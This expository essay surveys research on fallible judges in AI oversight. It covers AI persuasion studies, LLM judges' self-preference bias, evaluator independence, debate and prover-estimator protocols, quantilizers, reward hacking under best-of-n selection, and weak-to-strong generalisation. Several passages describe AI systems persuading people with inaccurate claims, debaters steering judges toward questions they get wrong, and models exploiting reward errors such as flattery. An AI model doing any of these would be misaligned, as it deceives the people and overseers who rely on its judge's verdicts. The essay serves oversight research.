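Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Such limits could help protect judges, but they only reduce the influence, since the coached debaters still moved people by 9.7 points.

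Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims mattered little. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come close to testing what happens when the persuader's aim is reversed. They had 3,996 Americans each talk to an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and told the system to argue either for or against it. The system substantially changed average belief in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing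 for it.

Instructing the system to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This looks more promising than warning the judge. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how AI systems talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments weakened the effect, but telling participants that the system would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken it. These participants were hearing arguments against conspiracy theories, though, so a warning might still help against false arguments.

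These effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes lasting changes in a judge's beliefs less worrying, but a judge often must rule right after reading the argument, when the effect is strongest.

Covert influence seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Another used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments changed attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation changed them by 21.

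The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI systems show in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world.

This is less reassuring about judges, whose job requires them to read the argument. A rater who checks one system's work every day also sees its arguments more often than most people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. But raters usually have instructions and can look things up, and participants in these experiments were not responsible for reaching a correct verdict. Judges may therefore be harder to sway than these results suggest, at least on questions where the facts can be checked independently.

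### AI judges and their own answers

An AI judge may have to judge its own answers. If it prefers one of them, it may be biased, or the answer may be better. Jinming Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these two explanations. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then asked each of the twenty models to choose between its own answer and an equally good one.

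The models judged each pair in both orders, and a model counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so both times. Its bias is this rate minus a baseline, which is how often it chose an answer picked in advance when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

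Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had almost no bias. Some were poor judges, so the 13 that could usually identify the better answer when the difference was large may be a better guide. Most of these were still biased, with six favouring themselves by more than 8 points and four favouring others by more than 8. The other three fell in between.

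Judging five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, separately and taking the majority result reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's bias fell by about 70%, which would still leave roughly 9 points.

Jinming Yang and colleagues define equal quality by the scores of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If LongCat valued something that these two overlooked, its different standard would look like favouritism. The same training shapes how a model writes and how it judges, so it could prefer its own answers without recognising them.

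More recent results conflict, possibly for this reason. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias did not depend on judges knowing who wrote an answer. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that apparent self-preference disappeared in ten judges once it controlled for other differences. In its uncontrolled comparison, GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than others' and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Labels naming the author did bias the judges, sometimes in favor of the labeled work and sometimes against it.

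If a judge's verdict changes when the name on an answer changes, the developer can hide the names. Hiding them won't remove a taste the judge shares with the answer's author. That shared taste is a systematic error, and it counts as capture only if someone chose the judge for it or trained the judge to have it.

A similar preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found signs of this preference in nine of 12 pairings between models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly preferred stories by models from their own family or with their own character. But judges with different characters scored identical stories differently, so a developer might get a better score just by choosing a judge with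 a suitable character.

In RLAIF, both answers usually come from the same model, so a judge's preference for one model's answers has little effect. This preference matters more when a company's model grades competitors' models.

### Who pays evaluators and who gives them access

A developer can get a favourable score even from evaluators it has no influence over, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose three outside evaluators honestly test a model, and each score has a typical random error of 4 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

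Developers that run their own evaluations have many more choices, including which test to use, which model grades it, how many attempts to allow and what to publish. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, appeared in Anthropic's announcement of the model, so readers have to trust that the company would also have published a disappointing result. This is no reason to think the score is wrong, and developers should test their own systems because they know them well and can test them early.

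Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves this. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to decide doubtful cases in the client's favour, and may do so without noticing. This bias is hard to detect from a single report, because nobody knows what the same evaluator would have concluded about a company that wasn't paying.

Even an evaluator who takes no money from developers needs their permission to test an unreleased model. The developer can decide which version to provide, how long to provide it, and whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning. After a critical report, the developer could offer less access next time, and the evaluator would have no other source for the model.

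The European Union's AI Act reduces this dependence for one evaluator, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. A developer that refuses the Commission therefore risks a penalty that it would not face for refusing a nonprofit.

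These powers don't give other evaluators a right to test models, and the Commission can't repeat every test that developers run. It may also have its own interests, such as attracting AI companies to Europe or appearing tough on them, so independence from developers doesn't guarantee an impartial verdict.

It is also unclear whether the powers cover tests that developers run before release. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, developers would still control access at the stage when an outside verdict could prevent a release.

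## Protocols built for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Independent funding and guaranteed access would remove some of the pressures on judges, but judges would still make mistakes. Some theorists therefore look for procedures with *tolerance*, meaning they give good results even when some final verdicts are wrong. Each proof of tolerance covers only particular kinds of mistake, so its value depends on whether real judges' mistakes are of those kinds.

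### Letting the opponent rewrite some verdicts

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a new rule for debates whose judge makes systematic errors. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. As before, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. But Bob may also mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

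With 1,000 equally weighted questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can rewrite ten of the judge's answers. If Alice's argument is a chain in which every step has to hold, he needs to rewrite only one to defeat it. If her claim rests on a majority of 21 separate supports and the judge accepts them all, Bob can turn ten against her and she still wins by 11 to 10. With 19 supports, she would lose by 10 to 9. She would also lose if all 21 supports came from the same survey, because Bob could rewrite the judge's answer about whether the survey was sound.

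Bob can use his rewrites to correct the judge. If the judge's mistakes would let a false claim through, Bob can replace exactly the wrong answers with the right ones. Alice then in effect faces a judge who never errs, so she loses if debate works with such a judge. But Bob can also use his rewrites against true claims, so Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any ε-fraction of wrong answers.

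Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power, and says the outcome is less clear when their power is limited. A real Bob may not know where the judge is wrong. He also can't list every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff decides which answers Bob may rewrite, and is reset to the same saved state before each decision so that he stays consistent. Before the debate, Cliff is tested on randomly drawn questions to check that he doesn't let Bob rewrite too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

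A more basic difficulty is that "a fraction of questions" means little until someone decides whether to count the questions people normally receive or the ones trained debaters end up putting to the judge. A judge might be right about 99% of ordinary questions on contracts, but debaters could learn to steer every dispute into the unusual 1% it gets wrong. The judge's error rate would then be 1% on ordinary questions and close to 100% on the questions debaters raise.

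Both ways of counting have a drawback. If Bob's allowance is a share of ordinary questions, it may cover every question in a specialised debate, because people rarely ask such questions otherwise. Alice could then hardly ever win. If the allowance is a share of the questions debaters ask, Bob has less power over any one debate, but the developer must make the strong assumption that the judge is right about nearly all of those questions. Training may have favoured them because they are hard to judge. The developer can at least identify these questions by watching the trained debaters.

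Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. He didn't see how an experiment could measure ε, since many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answers to compare with theirs. He also doubted that many claims would survive Bob's rewriting of answers. His example replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any computer program would eventually stop. Suppose the debate is about one particular program and all programs are weighted equally in ε. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to the dispute, so Bob can rewrite the answers for all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses what to rewrite after hearing the question, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff.

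In reply, Irving suggested two ways to set ε. Developers could compare an ordinary judge's answers with those of teams that have more time and expertise. This would give some idea of how often the judge is wrong, provided the teams are more accurate and the developers know which questions to sample. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they want done, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

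The first method can't detect mistakes that the expert team shares with the ordinary judge. The second shows how large an error tolerance, ε, a developer can set while keeping debate useful, but the judge's error rate may be higher. If debate is still useful at an ε of 1% but the judge is wrong on 3% of the relevant questions, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the developer has no obvious way to notice. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, added that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated. So ε may not be fixed, and a debater who learns to manipulate the judge would raise it.

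Irving's reply left the halting example unanswered. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gets round it by counting only the questions that bear on a single task. Its protocol also needs just one AI system, so it doesn't depend on having two equally capable debaters. Suppose that checking a contract takes 10,000 small human judgements, and that the result would be the same if any 100 of them changed. To make a bad contract pass, the AI system must misreport more than 100 judgements. A person who checks one at random will catch a lie more than 1% of the time, and 300 random checks will catch at least one about 95% of the time. A contract ten times as long would need no more checks if changing any 1% of its judgements also left the result the same.

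The full protocol is more complicated, because the AI system also has to prove that it asked the right questions. But the margin protects against the judge's mistakes too, so the result is still right even if the judge would get up to 100 of the 10,000 judgements wrong.

Not every task has such a margin. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol of this kind can work for all computations, essentially because the person has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them. They suggest creating a margin by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should work well for slips, but it won't help if everyone asked has the same misconception.

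### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail with a perfect judge if the honest debater can't find the flaw to show the judge. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal x's factors. Alice takes the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x, exactly one of which divides x, and splits them into ten ranges. She claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

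One of these ten claims is false. Bob would have to factor x to know which one, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for large enough numbers. So he guesses, and Alice splits the range he picked into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is one in a million, and a number with hundreds of digits takes many more rounds. In nearly every debate, the judge correctly confirms at the end that some number doesn't divide x, so Alice wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

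The earlier debate about counting primes didn't have this problem because Bob knew the right count for each half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation arose by itself in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. One earlier remedy was to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

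### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one. Alice's reward for that round is

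a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if false, and a is +1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The earlier rounds have smaller stakes and test whether Bob is consistent, by comparing his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply.

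Bob can now deal with the ten ranges. He says that each of Alice's ten claims is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false, which fits his view that x isn't prime. If Alice picks a range at random and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice could profit only if she knew where the factor is, and neither she nor Bob knows. In the older kind of debate, Bob lost if neither of them could find the flaw, but here Alice gains nothing from their failure to find it.

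Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If Alice gives the right answer, can answer all the subclaims she uses, and has an argument that is stable in a sense explained below, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is. *Soundness* means that a prover can't gain by being dishonest. Whatever Alice's strategy, some estimator can hold her average reward to little more than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she has to be right nearly always to earn the most.

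Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still succeed with a particular lie. It also assumes that Bob can use more computing power than Alice. The proof's estimate of how much more includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A trained estimator might need much less computing power, but the guarantee is only practical when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

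An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors in its parts have a limited effect on its conclusion. When each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. She would lose her majority only if at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies, a quarter of them, were wrong, so ρ is 4. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. If Alice instead needed all 60 studies to be right, ρ would be 60 and the limit would be 300%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

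The paper's original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 version. The original definition used *conditional* probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others), while the corrected one uses *marginal* probabilities (how likely each subclaim is on its own). If each of the 60 studies has a 5% chance of being wrong whatever the others show, 15 of them will hardly ever be wrong at once. But if each has a 5% chance overall, groups of studies that relied on the same faulty blood test could be wrong together. The corrected condition takes this possibility into account, so fewer arguments presumably meet it.

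The soundness result holds even when Alice's argument is unstable. But without stability, she may be unable to win with a true claim, because Bob can lower his probabilities slightly on many subclaims and leave no single one far enough off for her to challenge. A long mathematical proof is unstable in this way, since one false step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones.

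### How far stability protects against a bad verdict

Stability makes up for uncertainty about the subclaims, but not necessarily for an imprecise judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues encourage the idea that it does both when they defend the condition as natural for fuzzy human judgements. They argue that we should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on the way many imprecise subclaims combine.

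This is true up to a point, because the protection weakens quickly as the argument gets deeper. If the judge would be wrong on each of the simplest subclaims with probability at most e, the definition implies that a conclusion d levels up is wrong with probability at most ρᵈ × e. For a ρ of 4 and three levels, the multiplier is 64. In the worst case, the conclusion would then be wrong 6.4% of the time if the judge is wrong 0.1% of the time, and 64% of the time if the judge is wrong 1% of the time.

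Stability helps even less with systematic errors, because the last round treats the human verdict as the truth. Suppose the final subclaim is false and Bob gives it a probability of 0, but the judge always gets this kind of question wrong. Alice says 0 is too low and gets the full reward of 1. In training, she would learn to end debates on such questions, and Bob would learn to predict the judge's mistake rather than the truth.

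Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem and refer to Irving's proposal. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The sketch also lists "good human input" and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions. The input has to be good on the questions people are asked in debates, the same requirement that made ε so hard to determine.

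### A person who may get a check wrong

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a checker who knows what to check but may do it badly. In the main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. She then picks one at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if the check fails, and otherwise keeps picking requirements until she has enough evidence to accept it.

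Two numbers determine how much evidence a passed check provides. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Together they imply that a false claim passes each check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person first chooses how often she is willing to accept a false claim, say 5% of the time, and continues the review until the product of these probabilities falls below that limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds whatever answers the AI system gives, even if it adapts them during the review.

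Suppose a false claim would fail at least a tenth of the possible checks, so q, its chance of passing a random check, is at most 0.9. If a judge accepts only claims that pass every check, and she never makes mistakes, she needs 29 checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%. A judge who gets 1% of checks wrong also needs 29, even if her mistakes only let failed checks pass, since 0.901²⁹ ≈ 4.9%. But if her mistakes make true claims fail checks, she accepts a true claim only 0.99²⁹ ≈ 75% of the time.

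| Chance of a slip in each check | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 4.7% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 4.7% | 97% |
| 1% | 29 | 4.9% | 75% |
| 5% | 31 | 4.5% | 20% |

The table assumes, for simplicity, that the AI system always supplies the right records and that the person is equally reliable in every check. If the AI system failed to supply the right records in 1% of checks, the 75% would fall to about 56%.

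Most of these false fails seem avoidable. A second person could repeat every failed check, and the claim would be rejected only if both found a problem. If each person makes mistakes 1% of the time, independently of the other, a true claim would fail one check in 10,000. It would then pass all thirty checks 99.7% of the time, while a false claim would pass at most about 4.5% of the time. The second person would have little to do when the claim is true, since few checks would fail.

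Random checking works badly when a claim could be false in just one small way. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who does 90% of checks correctly, looking for a single conflict among 100 requirements, needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict about 1% of the time. Random checking needs more checks because it can draw the same requirements repeatedly and never draw the one with the conflict.

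Several small checks can still be better than one large one. To verify the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), a person could redo the entire multiplication, which exposes any error if she makes no mistakes. She could also use a shortcut that multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person doing the full multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five shortcut checks that together take the same effort would let a wrong product pass at most 3.3% of the time and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. This comparison depends on how much harder they assume the full multiplication is. When they halve its assumed mental load, the full multiplication also meets their targets for both kinds of error.

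No people took part in the paper's experiments, so the values of c are guesses. Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one language model questioned another and decided whether to accept its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku chose its own questions instead of running prescribed checks, so the results don't test the theorem. But they suggest that questioning a more capable model does little to help a judge who can't check its responses.

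The assumption about c also requires the person to be at least 99% reliable on every check that could come up, not just on average, even when the AI system words its answer to confuse her. If she always misreads time zones but gets everything else right, she could average 99% and still never notice a conflict caused by a time zone. So the protocol tolerates occasional mistakes, but not a type of check that she consistently gets wrong. It also needs claims that are either true or false, and Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, questions about preferences and contested judgements.

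### Fewer verdicts, each with more weight

Twenty-nine checks are manageable for a schedule, but a training run would take a lot of human time if every answer needed that many. Theorists have therefore asked how few human judgements debate needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a protocol whose judge needs to read only 23 bits to settle a computation of about a million operations, and they proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) that little improvement is possible. When the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge has to read at least about log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

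These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads every bit correctly. A judge who reads 23 bits, with a 1% chance of misreading each, will make at least one mistake 21% of the time, and one mistake may be enough to reverse the ruling. With so few bits, the judge can read each one three times and take the majority, which reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.7%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many judgements about human values such a debate would need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, comes closer to an answer for arguments that rest on human judgement. It replaces prover-estimator debate with a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice breaks up her claim and states an answer for each subclaim. Bob can either object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random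 and continue with it.

If Alice claims that each of 60 studies out of 90 supports her, but there is no majority, at least 15 of those 60 claims are false. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she claims the support of 50 studies out of 99, a single false claim would overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive. For arguments other than majority votes, he calculates how likely he should be to pick each subclaim.

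*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on the earlier guarantee in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Every debate ends in one human verdict, which exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this is 1 in 64, and 191 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. Judging every final question in an argument with 90 subclaims at each level would take 729,000 verdicts. The paper also proves that any protocol that can only put questions to people, without knowing how they reach their answers, needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts, so doing much better would require knowing more about how human judgement works.

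The proof again treats the human verdict as correct. If the judge instead wrongly fails 1% of true subclaims, and one loss is enough to reject Alice's claim, an honest Alice survives all 191 debates only 15% of the time. The developer could forgive a few losses, but would then need many more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. If the judge also wrongly passes 1% of false subclaims, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5%. Running 900 debates, nearly five times as many, and accepting claims with at most 14 losses would keep the chances of rejecting an honest Alice and of accepting a dishonest one each below 5%, as long as the judge's errors are independent.

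If a protocol needs only a few verdicts, a developer can put more effort into each. A hundred hours of expert time could produce 6,000 one-minute verdicts, or ten that each take ten hours and involve several specialists with access to the records. The longer verdicts should contain fewer slips, and the specialists can correct each other when one misses a fact.

But each verdict also matters more than it does in RLHF, where a wrong choice is one of many thousands and other raters' choices can outweigh it. When a debate narrows to one question, the judge's answer also settles the broader questions that depend on it. The damage can extend beyond a single debate, since one bad verdict can cause several mistakes in the learning problems that Lechner and colleagues studied. The debaters also influence which question comes last, so the questions the judge is worst at may come up far more often than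 they would in a random sample.

Extra time for the judge is therefore worthwhile only if it removes the errors that debaters can exploit, and it doesn't always remove them. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues did no better than if they had copied those answers. Before a developer replaces thousands of quick verdicts with a few slow ones, it would be worth testing whether the slow ones are right more often on the questions that trained debaters choose.

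## Designs that rely less on the last verdict

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and reduce how much depends on each verdict. Some designs optimize less heavily for the judge's scores or correct for its errors, and others use evidence that doesn't come from the judge.

### Optimising less

Training does the most damage when it finds the rare bad answer that a judge rates highly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than looking for the highest score (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The trusted distribution might be the actions people usually take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one.

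A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution to pick any given action. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if the judge gives the most harmful actions the highest scores. Suppose one in 100,000 of a language model's answers is seriously harmful but the judge mistakes it for an excellent one. With q = 0.01, the developer picks at random from the top-rated 1,000 of every 100,000 answers, so the harmful one comes up at most once in 1,000 picks. A developer who always took the top-rated answer might get the harmful one every time.

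Best-of-n, the selection method that Gao and colleagues studied, has a similar limit because it can only select answers the model has written. The harmful answer appears in about one batch in 1,000 when n is 100, and in about 45% of batches when n is 60,000, the largest value they tested. For the same limit, a quantilizer scores slightly better. With q = 0.01, its picks outrank 99.5% of ordinary answers on average, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100.

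A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that harm the judge overlooks costs an average of 0.0002 per action under the trusted distribution. In the worst case, the quantilizer's average result is

1 − q/2 − 0.0002/q

This is about 0.5 if it copies the trusted distribution (q = 1), 0.98 if q is 0.02, and −1 if q is 0.0001.

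The post *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee depends on the overlooked effects being harmful, not beneficial. If 1% of ordinary actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, the hidden effects average zero, but the top 1% of actions by score could all be harmful. In that case, only copying the trusted distribution is safe.

Experiments with softer selection have had modest results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. A separate program scored 75 candidates, and a higher score made a candidate more likely to be selected but didn't guarantee it. At good settings, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by about 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without any selection. Very soft selection lost most of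 this gain, and the best setting depended on the kind of scoring error.

Developers therefore have to tune how strongly they select for high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the settings they must choose from two to one by drawing the number of candidates at random. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, on which a reward model is least reliable. *When to use quantilization* warns that an agent maximising a penalised score can still settle on one harmful action. Choosing from a small sample reduces this risk, for the same reason that best-of-n has a limit.

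The main objection to quantilizers concerns the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where such a heap would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. If 5% of ordinary answers flatter the user and the judge always overrates flattery, the top 1% could consist entirely of flattery. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits flattery only to 100 times its original share, or 500%.

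*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar condition. Its agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and a few of those rewards are false. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8 and five are false, the average true reward is at least 0.76. If the agent raises its threshold until only six states are left, five of them could be the false ones.

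Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. If each of 1,000 independent decisions has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is 63%. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but assumes that the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. That assumption would fail if several steps looked harmless individually but were dangerous together.

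### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer who knows how a judge tends to go wrong can still learn from the judge's wrong verdicts. In Lang and Forré's model, a rater's score is the sum of the features she believes she saw, each multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose she gives 10 points to a video of a robot hand only hovering in front of a ball. If the developer knows she believed the hand had grasped the ball, he can infer from the 10 points that she values grasping, and reward actual grasps in training.

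The scores may still be ambiguous. If a rater thinks the arm moved smoothly in every video where she sees a grasp, a developer can't tell whether she values the grasp or the smooth movement. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs vary enough between videos to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. But a developer rarely knows what a rater believed. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to construct a set of possible beliefs broad enough to include the real ones, though this is still only a proposal.

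Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some knowledge of the judge is necessary. Suppose a rater gives higher marks to answers that compliment her. Her marks fit several explanations:

| What she wants | How she judges |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Well, except that compliments sway her |
| Exactly the answers she marks highly | Perfectly |
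| Nothing in particular | By habit |
| The opposite of accurate answers | She fails to get what she wants in exactly the way that produces these marks |

All four predict the same marks, so collecting more marks won't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given the right assumptions about the person's mistakes.

Choosing the simplest of such explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. The explanation that she wants exactly what she marks highly is about as short as a description of her marks. The explanation that she wants inaccurate answers is the sensible one with two signs reversed, so it is hardly any longer. A system that chose by simplicity could infer the opposite of her values.

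Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones. Even if they are wrong, and a person's real wants and biases are the shortest way to describe their behaviour, simplicity would give little reason to prefer those wants to their opposites.

People do recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI system. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Hardly anyone would conclude that the student wanted to miss it.

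Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the researchers know the person's goals in some of the tasks. They then tried to infer the goals of simulated people who moved around a small grid and had biases such as short-sightedness. Learning the bias from data worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network that learned the bias planned inaccurately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning it.

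The most practical assumption for a developer seems to be that the goals are known. If raters overrate confident writing on questions with known answers, the developer can correct for that bias on other questions. But Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A rater who resists confident writing in arithmetic may still be swayed by it in an essay on ethics.

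### Learning beyond the labels

A capable model may not need its judge's errors corrected if it already understands the task and uses the labels only to work out which task it is supposed to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They called the result *weak-to-strong generalisation* when the strong model became more accurate than its labels, and measured it by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

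(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions, which made it less likely to copy the weaker model's mistakes. The results were much worse for reward models, the part of RLHF where a fallible judge matters most.

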